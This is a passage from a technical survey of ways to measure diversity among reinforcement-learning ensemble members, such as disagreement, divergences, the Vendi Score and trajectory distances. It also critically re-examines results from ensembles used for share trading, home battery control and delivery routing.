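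An average over pairs doesn't show how the members group together. Four members have an average disagreement of 50% if three are identical and the fourth always differs from them. The average is also 50% if all four agree in a quarter of the states and split two against two in the rest. In a majority vote, the fourth member of the first ensemble never changes an action, while the second ensemble ties in most states. The survey therefore adds two measures for whole groups, the share of inputs on which any two members differ and the largest disagreement between any pair. In the example with three members, both are 50%. The survey calls the first measure "ambiguity", but it is unrelated to what Krogh and Vedelsby call by that name.

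### Close calls and costly mistakes

Comparing only the members' most likely actions can misrepresent how much their policies differ. If one member goes left with probability 0.51 and otherwise right, and another goes left with probability 0.49, they count as disagreeing completely, although they behave almost identically. Members that go left with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreeing, although the first goes right about half the time and the second almost never does. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to show the same problem in comparisons of language models.

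This matters little for a majority vote, which ignores confidence, but it does matter for an ensemble that uses mean aggregation.

Every disagreement also counts equally, whether the two actions lead to the same place or one of them ends the game. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a way to separate these cases, to help people see how two agents differ. One agent plays while the other names the action it would have taken. When their choices differ, the second agent goes its own way for a few steps, five in the game Frogger and ten in a driving simulation. The importance of the disagreement is the difference in value between the two states where the agents end up:

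$$\text{importance} = \big|V(s_{\text{first agent}}) - V(s_{\text{second agent}})\big|$$

$V$ adds the two agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If both agents rate one final state at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the importance is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right but both end up in the same position, the importance is 0. The method requires value estimates and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Amitai and Amir note that the estimates may be wrong, which is most likely in unseen states.

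With classifiers, it is at least possible to tell whether a disagreement rate is high. Two classifiers that are both right give the same answer, so at least one is wrong wherever they differ. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, then:

$$|e_1 - e_2| \;\le\; \text{disagreement} \;\le\; \min(e_1 + e_2,\, 1)$$

Two classifiers with error rates of 4% and 6% must disagree on between 2% and 10% of inputs. The survey describes a measure that rescales disagreement from this range to a value between 0 and 1, so a disagreement of 7% becomes (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.63.

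Two policies can choose different actions in many states without either making a mistake, because a state can have several best actions, as in the open part of a maze. When each input has only one correct label, two classifiers can't both be right where they disagree, so if they disagree on 15% of inputs, at least one has an error rate of 7.5% or more.

### Which states, and when in training

Action disagreement depends on which states the agent visits, even when the ensemble members stay the same. The three members in the first example disagree only in states 2 and 3. If an agent spends 90% of its time in states 1 and 4, their action disagreement falls from 33% to 7%. If it visits only states 2 and 3, disagreement rises to 67%.

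Researchers therefore have to decide whose states to use. Amitai and Amir run their comparison twice, with each agent in turn controlling the game. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which measures how much policies vary between training runs, evaluates each training method on the states that its own policies reach. This captures variation in the situations the agents encounter, but methods are scored on different states, so one may look more consistent only because its agents reach easier states.

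For generalisation, diversity should be measured on states from contexts outside training. A diversity term normally acts on training states, and members that differ there may still behave alike elsewhere. Zhumabekov, May and colleagues (2023), in *Ensembling Diverse Policies Improves Generalizability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied policies that control home batteries and measured their diversity on buildings and months that the policies had not trained on.

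Action disagreement also depends on when training stops. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared an agent's preferred actions before and after a single network update. In Atari games, the preferred action changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2, both value-based agents. Late in training, after scores had stopped improving, it still changed in about 5% of states per update. In an informal survey, more than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Their median estimate was 1,000, and the measured number was about one.

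Schaul and colleagues called this policy churn and traced it mainly to noisy updates in deep networks. Most changes were not swaps between equivalent actions. Churn was lower with a training method that widens the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, so near-ties in value account for some of it. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) also describes churn in policy networks, where training on one batch of states changes the outputs for other states.

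Two copies of the same member, saved a few updates apart, may disagree substantially, so the disagreement between successive versions of one member would be a useful baseline for an ensemble. Yang and colleagues found 15.9% disagreement with their diversity term and 14.3% without it, a difference smaller than the change that Schaul and colleagues measured after one update. PPO limits the size of its updates, so its policies may change less from one update to the next.

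### Distances between action probabilities

Measures that use the full probabilities avoid the problem of close calls. The simplest is total variation distance, which Schaul and colleagues used:

$$\text{TV}(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_i(a \mid s) - \pi_j(a \mid s)\big|$$

The total variation distance between two policies in a given state is the amount of probability that would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. For deterministic policies, its average over states equals action disagreement.

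KL divergence depends on which policy comes first, and it has no upper limit. It is infinite if the second policy gives zero probability to an action that the first sometimes takes. Hong and colleagues had to clip their distance measure because extremely high values made training unstable. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not depend on the order and cannot exceed $\ln K$ for $K$ policies. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) uses it as its diversity measure.

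The table shows these measures for the same two pairs of members. It includes the overlap that EPPO penalises, for which a lower value is supposed to mean more diversity.

| Measure | 0.51/0.49 and 0.49/0.51 | 0.51/0.49 and 0.99/0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Action disagreement | 100% | 0% |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| KL divergence of the first from the second | 0.0008 | 1.57 |
| KL divergence of the second from the first | 0.0008 | 0.62 |
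| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| EPPO's overlap | 0.4998 | 0.5098 |

The second pair differs far more than the first when measured by total variation or either divergence. The first pair differs more when measured by action disagreement, and slightly more when measured by EPPO's overlap.

The distances also differ in how they weight changes in probability. Moving from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 is a total variation of 0.1, and so is moving from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1 and 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.005 in the first case and 0.036 in the second, because it gives more weight to ruling an action out. *HyperMARL* (2024), a paper on teams of agents, prefers a Jensen–Shannon distance on the grounds that total variation records only the largest difference between two distributions. That is misleading for a choice between separate actions, because the largest difference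 is taken over sets of actions and equals half the sum of the absolute differences for individual actions.

### Continuous actions

When an action is a number, such as a steering angle, members almost never choose exactly the same one, so action disagreement would be close to 100%. Zhumabekov and colleagues instead use the standard deviation of the members' actions around their mean $\bar a$:

$$D_a(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big(a_k(s) - \bar a(s)\big)^2}$$

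The standard deviation of the members' actions in a state is the square root of the ambiguity in that state. For three members that steer 30 degrees left, 28 degrees left and 30 degrees right, it is 28 degrees. A reader cannot tell from this number that two members agree and the third goes the other way round an obstacle. If an action has several parts, such as steering and braking, the result also depends on the units of each.

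Each of their policies also gives a standard deviation for its own action, which Zhumabekov and colleagues treat as the policy's uncertainty. To measure how much members differ in uncertainty, they divide the spread of these standard deviations by their average. Members with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 score 0.71, and multiplying all three by ten does not change the score. They do not use this measure for the actions themselves, because actions can be negative and their average can be zero, as when one member steers 30 degrees left and another steers 30 degrees right.

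System Neural Diversity, a measure for teams of agents, combines differences in the action and in its uncertainty. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for policies whose actions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

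$$W_2(\pi_i, \pi_j) = \sqrt{\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 + \|\sigma_i - \sigma_j\|^2}$$

A policy with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is 0.5 away from one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The team's score is the average distance over all pairs of agents and a sample of observations. *Graph-SND* (2026) notes that this requires agents with the same observations and actions, a condition that members of an ensemble normally meet. *System Neural Diversity* (2023), which introduced the measure, warns that reducing so much behaviour to one number loses a lot of information. The paper first builds a table of the distances between all pairs, which would reveal groups of similar members.

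### EPPO's overlap penalty

EPPO's diversity term is the average overlap over all pairs of members:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\,\pi_j(a \mid s)$$

The overlap between two members is the probability that they draw the same action. Yang and colleagues chose this measure over KL divergence and other options because it takes little computation.

The penalty can fall without any member becoming different from the others. If all members have the same policy $\pi$, the penalty is $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)^2$. With two actions of probability 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If all members change these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, it falls to 0.50 because their shared policy has become more random.

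The same effect occurs when the members differ. Squaring the sum of the members' probabilities for an action gives their individual squares plus twice the products of all pairs:

$$K^2\,\hat\pi(a)^2 = \sum_k \pi_k(a)^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\pi_i(a)\,\pi_j(a)$$

The average of the individual squares equals $\hat\pi(a)^2$ plus the members' average squared distance from $\hat\pi(a)$. Substituting this and adding up over the actions gives:

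$$\mathcal{L}_d = \underbrace{\sum_a \hat\pi(a)^2}_{\text{how predictable the ensemble is}} - \frac{1}{K-1}\underbrace{\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_a \big(\pi_k(a) - \hat\pi(a)\big)^2\right]}_{\text{how much the members differ}}$$

Only the second part measures differences between members, and its weight is one third with EPPO's usual four members and one half with three. At the maze junction, where one member strongly preferred right and the other two slightly preferred left, the penalty is 0.467 − 0.096/2 = 0.419. If all three members instead chose each of the three exits with equal probability, the penalty would be 0.333. The identical members therefore count as more diverse, because their penalty is lower.

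When members are identical, the term also pushes all of them away from the action they favour. This makes them less decisive but does not separate them, so they can only diverge if they already differ. The PPO part of the loss opposes this push where one action is clearly better, but where the actions are about equally good, little stops the members from becoming more random together. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about policy entropy, a common measure of diversity, noting that more randomness does not guarantee meaningful diversity.

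Yang and colleagues used action disagreement to check that the diversity term worked. An increase in disagreement is weak evidence of this, because less decisive members more often rate their top actions almost equally, so small differences between members change the preferred action more often.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two policies may agree often only because both use one action most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

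$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the expected rate if each policy kept its overall mix of actions but chose independently of the other. In the first example, members 1 and 2 agree in three of the four states. Member 1 prefers left in half of the states and member 2 in a quarter, so chance agreement is (1/2)(1/4) + (1/2)(3/4) = 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Members 1 and 3 agree in half of the states, which equals their chance agreement, so their kappa is 0.

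If two policies in a platform game each move right in 90% of states, and their exceptions are unrelated, they disagree in only 18% of states. Their kappa is 0, which means they agree no more often than expected by chance. But both policies may move right because the goal is there, and kappa then discounts agreement that comes from competence. If both move right in every state, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined.

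Goel and colleagues correct for accuracy instead. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions are both right on 81% by chance, compared with 25% for models that are right half the time. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, has the same form as kappa, but its observed agreement is the overlap of the models' probabilities, averaged over questions. This is the quantity that EPPO penalises. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and each question has $n$ options, then:

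$$p_e = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar p_1)(1 - \bar p_2)}{n - 1}$$

With four options, two models that give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on average have a chance agreement of 0.813. If their observed agreement is 0.85, the score is 0.20, so they agree slightly more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Because the measure uses overlap, it has a similar weakness to EPPO's term. If two identical models assign probability 0.5 to each of two options on every question, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.5, so they score 0, as if they were independent. The correction for chance agreement also requires a known correct answer for every question, which most states in reinforcement learning do not have.

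### Measures of a whole population

The average distance between pairs of policies can be high because of one unusual member. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024) describes how this can happen in training when all policies but one optimise task performance and the remaining one moves far enough away to satisfy the diversity term. The paper instead uses the smallest distance between any two policies, which is zero whenever two policies are identical.

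Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace distances between pairs with a measure of the whole population. They represent each policy $i$ by a list $\phi_i$ of its actions in a sample of states. They then turn the distance between two lists into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi_i - \phi_j\|^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

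The length scale $l$ sets how far apart two policies must be to count as different. The diversity of the population is the determinant of the matrix of all similarities. For two policies it is:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ k & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - k^2$$

The determinant of the similarity matrix is 0.19 for two policies with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.75 for two with a similarity of 0.5. It reflects the volume that the policies span. A population that contains a duplicate spans no volume, so its determinant is 0.

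Parker-Holder and colleagues use a small task with five best policies to compare the average distance between policies with the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. Each policy consists of two actions: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The average distance between all pairs is 1.93. Replacing the middle policy with a copy of a corner one raises the average to 2.05, although the population has lost a solution, while the determinant falls to 0. They also prove that in a finite task with enough distinct optimal policies, there is a weight on the determinant for which the training objective is highest only when all policies in the population are optimal and no two are the same.

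The measure gives a score of 0 to a population of ten policies with one duplicate, the same as it gives to ten identical policies. The score also depends heavily on the length scale $l$. Two policies at a distance of 1 score 0.11 if $l$ is 3, 0.63 if it is 1 and almost exactly 1 if it is 0.3. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that their lists of actions are not overly sensitive to how they sample the states, but actions in trivial states still count as much as any others.

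The Vendi Score uses the same kind of similarity matrix but handles duplicates better. *VendiRL* (2025) describes it as an effective number of different items. Dividing the matrix by the number of policies, $n$, gives eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi Score of $n$ policies ranges from 1 if they are identical to $n$ if they are completely dissimilar. Two policies with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 policies, and two with a similarity of 0.5 as 1.75. If a population has two identical policies and one that is completely dissimilar, the determinant of the similarity matrix is 0 but the Vendi Score is 1.89.

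A population can also get a high score by including policies that differ because they fail. Two papers from October 2026 address this. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first discards policies whose return is below a set share of the best policy's, 10% in most tasks. It also reports the remaining policies' average return multiplied by their Vendi Score. This product alone doesn't show whether return or diversity changed, since an average return of 8 with a score of 1.5 gives the same 12 as an average of 6 with a score of 2. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) calculates the score only among a robot's successful attempts, and compares policies at an equal number of successes because a policy that succeeds more often would otherwise have more chances to show variety.

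*Habitats* (2026) compares policies by their results instead of their behaviour. It tests each policy on its own task and on the other policies' tasks, then calculates the distance between two policies from the angle between their lists of scores. Policies that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two tasks have a distance of 1, and policies that score (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a distance of 0.2. With contexts in place of tasks, the measure would show whether members succeed in different mazes, which is close to what an ensemble needs. It misses differences in behaviour that do not affect the score. It also ignores overall skill, so policies that score (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) have a distance of 0.

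### Measures of where policies go

Measures that use actions can be misleading even when they include the probability of every action. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows this with policies that cross a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Two stay close to the diagonal and a third follows the edge, so a person would call the first two similar.

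| Measure | Both near the diagonal | One near the diagonal, one along the edge |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between actions | Infinite | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between actions | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Earth mover's distance between actions | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The earth mover's distance, a form of Wasserstein distance, gives the opposite of a person's judgement when applied to actions. The two divergences do not distinguish the pairs. Only the distance between positions agrees with that judgement.

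Fu and colleagues give a more realistic example from a football simulation. One player stands idle at the back and outputs arbitrary actions, which do not affect the game. Measures based on actions can give a high diversity score even though the team's strategy is the same.

The usual measures of which states the policies visit ignore the distance between those states, so they treat two routes with no square in common as equally different whether the routes run side by side or at opposite ends of the grid. Fu and colleagues therefore match the states that one policy visits with those that the other visits and average the distances between matched states. This requires a meaningful distance between states. Positions provide one, but pixel differences may not, because two images of a maze can be nearly identical when the mouse is on opposite sides of a wall.

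Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, compare trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in an episode. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar trajectories are within each policy and between the two:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(x, x')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(y, y')\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are trajectories from one policy, $y$ and $y'$ are trajectories from the other, and $k$ is their similarity. Suppose one policy always goes left round an obstacle and the other picks left or right at random at the start. If trajectories have a similarity of 1 when they take the same route and 0 when they take different routes, the squared MMD is 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. Two identical policies score 0 even if both act at random, so the measure avoids the flaw in EPPO's overlap.

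The method scores a new policy by its distance to the most similar known policy, so a single outlier cannot raise the score. But it compares trajectories step by step, over the length of the shorter one. If a mouse pauses for one step and then follows the same route as a known policy, its position differs at every later step.

Another approach, which Fu and colleagues mention, measures the mutual information between states and the identity of the policy that visited them. In practice, a classifier looks at a state and guesses which of the $K$ policies was acting. If $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to the correct policy $z$, then:

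$$I(s; z) \;\ge\; \ln K + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z \mid s)\big]$$

If four equally frequent policies visit the same states, the best classifier assigns each a probability of 0.25, and the right-hand side is 0. If the classifier always assigns the correct policy a probability of 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.16. Its maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Once the classifier can identify every policy with certainty, further differences between the policies do not increase this value. The classifier may also identify a policy by a harmless habit, such as always stopping one square short of a wall.

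All of these measures describe members acting alone. An ensemble policy mixes its members' actions at every step, so it may follow none of their routes. Members that take very different routes can also agree in every state the ensemble reaches.

### Similarity inside the networks

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, compare the activity of the networks' internal units. Two networks process the same inputs, and for each network the researchers build a matrix of how similarly it responds to every pair of inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) then compares the matrices $K$ and $L$:

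$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\,\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

HSIC measures how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. CKA is 0 when two networks organise the inputs in unrelated ways and 1 when they organise them in the same way.

Sheikh and Bölöni trained two networks of different sizes to learn a sine wave, using different starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. The similarity of their outputs was 0% before training and 98% after. This is unsurprising because both were learning the same function, and two good policies might become similar for the same reason. Sheikh and Bölöni also tracked two Q-functions in the game Catcher and found lower returns when their internal similarity was highest. This was a single training run, so it does not show which caused the other.

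Their diversity terms reward differences between the overall sizes of the networks' weights, measured with formulas for income inequality rather than with CKA. But in a common type of network, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the overall size without changing any output. Networks can therefore satisfy these terms and still compute the same function. CKA has a milder form of this problem, because members can represent a state differently but choose the same action.

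### What each measure needs and misses

Most of these measures need no rewards or correct answers, so they can be computed in unseen states. But like diversity measures for classifiers, they cannot show which member is right.

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action disagreement | Preferred actions in sampled states | Different first choices | Confidence and the cost of a wrong choice |
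| Disagreement weighted by value | Value estimates and a simulator that can go back | Choices that lead to better or worse states | Errors in the value estimates |
| Total variation | Action probabilities | The share of probability that differs | Whether the difference matters |
| KL divergence | Action probabilities, none of them zero | Actions that one member nearly rules out | Whether the difference matters; a few extreme states can dominate |
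| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Action probabilities | Each member's distance from the average | Whether the difference matters |
| Standard deviation of actions | Continuous actions on a common scale | Spread around the average action | Whether members form groups |
| System Neural Diversity | Means and standard deviations of actions | Differences in actions and in their uncertainty | Groups, once averaged into one number |
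| EPPO's overlap | Action probabilities | Different choices | The distinction between different members and random ones |
| Cohen's kappa | Preferred actions | Agreement beyond each member's usual mix of actions | Agreement that comes from shared skill |
| Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, 2025 | Probabilities and correct answers | Shared mistakes beyond those expected from accuracy | The distinction between different models and unsure ones |
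| Determinant of similarities | Actions in sampled states and a length scale | Whether every member is distinct | How many duplicates there are |
| Vendi Score | A similarity between policies | The effective number of different policies | Quality |
| Vendi Score of successful policies or attempts, 2026 | A similarity and a threshold for success | Different ways to succeed | Useful differences among members that fall short |
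| Distance between score profiles, 2026 | Returns on a range of tasks | Members that succeed at different tasks | Different ways to earn the same score, and overall skill |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Sample episodes and a similarity between trajectories | Different routes and different mixtures of routes | That a delayed route is the same route |
| Distance between visited states | Sample episodes and a distance between states | How far apart the routes are | Different actions that lead to the same states |
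| Guessing which policy acted | Sample episodes and a trained classifier | Whether the policies are distinguishable | How much, and in what respect, they differ |
| Similarity of internal representations | Access to the networks' internal activity | Different ways of representing states | Whether the actions differ |

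## Experiments that push the members apart

Three studies, on share trading, home battery control and delivery routing, report scores on unseen states for a single policy, an ensemble without a diversity term and an ensemble with one. The ensemble with the term did best in each study, but the term usually added little. The researchers in the routing study also tuned the term on the test data, and those in the battery study may have done the same.

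### Three tests on unseen conditions

EPPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains four policies at once. Only the ensemble policy, which averages the members' action probabilities, acts in the environment, and every member learns from all the data it gathers. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_k + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_e + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the PPO loss of member $k$, $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the PPO loss of the ensemble policy, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the average overlap between members. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two. The members' own losses partly counteract the diversity term. PPO penalises a policy for moving too far from the policy that collected the data. In EPPO the ensemble policy collects the data, so the penalty pulls all four members towards it.

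In the stock-market test, the agent receives an order to buy or sell a set amount of a stock on a given day, and spreads the trades over the available time. Its price advantage measures how much better it does than a rule that trades equal amounts at every step. Yang and colleagues estimate that an extra 1.0 of price advantage adds about 0.5% to the annual return at a daily turnover of 20%. One dataset has 845,006 training orders from 2018 and 455,332 test orders from March to August 2019. The other has training orders from July 2018 to June 2019 and test orders from September 2019 to February 2020. In each dataset, the two months between training and testing are used to choose among the trained policies.

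Zhumabekov and colleagues trained policies to charge and discharge home batteries, using a year of hourly records from 15 houses in California. They trained the policies on the first five months of data from five houses and tested them on the remaining seven months from the other ten. Each of the three groups of five houses served in turn as the training set, with five runs per group, for 15 runs in total. The score is the cost of electricity and carbon emissions as a percentage of the cost without a battery, so lower is better. Each of the four ensemble members acts in its own copy of the training houses, and all share one critic, a network that estimates future return. The diversity term is the determinant measure of Parker-Holder and colleagues.

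In *Ensemble-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Routing Problems under Distribution Shift*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues trained agents to plan delivery routes for 100 customers, using vehicles of limited capacity. An agent builds a route one customer at a time, and the ensemble averages its four members' probabilities for each choice. The training maps combined several random distortions, while each of the 10,000 test maps came from one of five kinds, such as clustered customers. The score is how much longer the routes are than those of a strong conventional solver. They kept the members different by leaving the rewards of a random selection of routes out of each member's training, and by adding two terms to the loss that favour differences between the members' weights.

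### Dividing the gain

The table divides each improvement over a single policy into the part due to having several members and the part due to pushing them apart. Higher scores are better for trading, while lower scores are better for batteries and routes.

| Test | Single policy | Plain ensemble | Ensemble pushed apart | Gain from several members | Gain from pushing apart | Share from pushing apart |
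|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, March to August 2019 | 7.43 | 8.38 | 8.82 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 32% |
| Trading, September 2019 to February 2020 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 6.31 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Batteries, 40 training episodes | 83.49 | 83.11 | 82.53 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 60% |
| Batteries, 80 episodes | 84.54 | 83.02 | 82.11 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 37% |
| Batteries, 120 episodes | 92.49 | 82.92 | 82.26 | 9.57 | 0.66 | 6% |
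| Routes | 2.423 | 2.311 | 2.055 | 0.112 | 0.256 | 70% |

The diversity term's share of the total gain varies from 6% to 70%, but in the battery test this is mostly because the single policy got worse during training. Its cost on new houses rose from 83.49% to 92.49%, so the gain from having several members grew 25-fold, while the gain from the diversity term stayed between 0.58 and 0.91 points.

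The size of the diversity term's gain is therefore more informative than its share, and the gain is modest. Zhumabekov (2023), in his thesis on the same experiments, *Ensembling Diverse Policies Improves Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, puts the cost of a controller with perfect knowledge of the future at 70%. After 80 episodes, the plain ensemble's cost was 13.02 points higher, and the diversity term narrowed that gap by 0.91 points, or 7%. In the trading tests, the term was worth about 0.2% a year on one dataset and 0.05% on the other, by Yang and colleagues' conversion.

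Yang and colleagues also report the reward that the agents trained on, which subtracts a penalty for moving the market price. EPPO raised this reward from 5.51 to 5.99 in the 2019 test and from 3.30 to 3.57 in the later one, and the term accounted for about a third of the gain in both. But in the later test a majority vote among four separately trained policies reached 3.44, which is 0.13 below EPPO.

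Most of the gain in the routing result, which looks like the strongest case for pushing members apart, did not come from a diversity term. Jiang and colleagues removed one component at a time. Without the random masking of rewards and the separate random starting weights, the routes were 2.201% longer than the solver's, which is 0.146 percentage points worse than with the full method. Removing one or the other of the two terms that reward different weights increased the gap by only 0.035 or 0.063 points. Masking gives each member a different sample of the training signal, so it is closer to bagging than to a reward for disagreement. The table has no version with both terms removed, so it doesn't show their combined effect.

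### What the plain ensembles gained from

In the trading tests, the gain from using several members came from both averaging their policies and training them together. Averaging four separately trained PPO policies gave a price advantage of 7.87 in the 2019 test and 5.98 in the later one. Training the members together, on shared data and with the ensemble's own loss, raised these scores by 0.51 and 0.23, to 8.38 and 6.21. Joint training therefore added more than the diversity term did in either test.

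Sharing data is probably part of the reason. Each EPPO member learns from everything the ensemble collects, whereas members that train separately learn only from their own experience. In two grid worlds that reward the agent only for reaching a goal, the ensembles of separately trained members never scored, although a single PPO policy did.

In the battery test, the ensembles' apparent resistance to overfitting has a simpler partial explanation. Zhumabekov and colleagues count a pass through the training data by each member as one episode, so that every method gets the same total. After 120 episodes, a single policy has gone through the same five months 120 times, but each member of a four-policy ensemble has done so only 30 times. The thesis gives costs after 120 episodes for several sizes of ensemble, all with the diversity term except the single policy:

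| Members | Passes through the data by each member | Cost on new houses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 92.49% |
| 2 | 60 | 84.76% |
| 4 | 30 | 82.26% |
| 8 | 15 | 81.76% |

The single policy still scored 83.49% after 40 passes through the data and worsened only later. No member of the four-policy ensembles made that many passes, so the members may have avoided overfitting partly because each trained for less time. A single policy could get the same benefit by stopping early. Shorter training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the shared critic learned from all four members' experience. The single policy at 40 episodes, its best result in the table, is a fairer baseline. Compared with it, the plain ensemble at 120 episodes gained 0.57 points, and the diversity term added 0.66.

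Larger ensembles did not always help. EPPO's price advantage in the 2019 test was 7.49 with two members, 8.82 with four and 8.64 with eight. With two members, its price advantage was barely higher than a single policy's, and its reward was lower (4.42 against 4.57). Yang and colleagues suggest that two members overlap too little for averaging to find a consensus. The overlap penalty may also contribute, because it weights its reward for differences by $1/(K-1)$. Unless Yang and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to match, the push apart was three times as strong with two members as with four. They tested different sizes only with the penalty, so the effect of size alone remains unknown.

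In the battery test, ensembles of four and eight members did not differ significantly, which is why Zhumabekov and colleagues used four.

### How reliable the gains are

Yang and colleagues average each trading score over ten training runs but don't report how much the runs differed, which matters for gains this small. With ten runs per method, the standard error of a difference is about 0.45 times the standard deviation between runs. The gain of 0.44 is therefore more than two standard errors from zero only if the standard deviation is below 0.49, and the gain of 0.10 only if it is below 0.11. Going from four members to eight changed the score by 0.18, which they did not treat as an improvement.

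The hundreds of thousands of test orders do not settle the matter either, because all the orders in a test come from the same six months of one market. The two datasets therefore provide only two tests of unfamiliar conditions.

Zhumabekov and colleagues compared their runs with a rank test. The ensemble with the diversity term tended to have lower costs than the plain one at 40, 80 and 120 episodes, and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance was 5% or less. This is better evidence than the trading result, although the 15 runs use only three different groups of training houses.

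The result for the diverse battery ensemble is the best of four strengths of the diversity term (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), while the plain ensemble had no such setting to tune. Even if all four strengths were equally good, the best of four noisy averages would look better than a typical one by about one standard error. The thesis describes choosing the other settings by training cost on houses 1 to 5, but for the diversity strength it gives only test costs and mentions no separate validation data. Zhumabekov and colleagues may therefore have chosen the strength on the test houses. This probably matters little for their main ensemble, where the four strengths did not differ significantly, but it could matter more for the other ways of combining actions that they tried.

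Jiang and colleagues state that they tuned the strengths of their two terms on the test sets, so their result probably overstates the benefit on new kinds of map. Yang and colleagues kept separate months for choosing policies, the soundest of the three procedures.

### How different the members became

A diversity term is meant to improve an ensemble by making its members differ more. Yang and colleagues designed their term to make members' action probabilities orthogonal, which would mean that no two members ever choose the same action. But action disagreement rose only from 14.3% to 15.9% on the 2019 dataset, and they report no figure for the other dataset, where the term's gain was smallest.

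They also describe the states used to calculate these percentages only as "a set of states", so it is unclear whether the members differed in the months the test covered.

Zhumabekov and colleagues measured diversity in the test houses and months, and found that the term made the members differ much more in both their actions and their levels of certainty. Their study therefore links diversity to performance on unseen data more clearly, though it still compares averages. Neither study checks whether the ensembles gained most in the states where their members differed most.

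### Better generalisation or better training

An agent can score higher on a test because it generalises better or because it learned more in training. These explanations are easy to confuse when a study reports only test scores, as Yang and colleagues do for trading.

Their results on Atari video games suggest that better training was at least part of the benefit. There the agents were scored on the games they trained on, after 10 million steps and averaged over five runs:

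| Game | Single PPO policy | EPPO without the diversity term | EPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,174.6 | 1,173.2 | 1,984.0 |
| Amidar | 283.8 | 304.6 | 439.7 |
| Pong | 20.8 | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,110.2 | 1,580.8 | 1,881.2 |

The diversity term produced the whole gain in Alien and 87% of it in Amidar. Those shares are much higher than in trading, although the games do not test unseen contexts. Yang and colleagues expect diverse members to explore more, which could have produced a better trading policy for both familiar and unfamiliar months.

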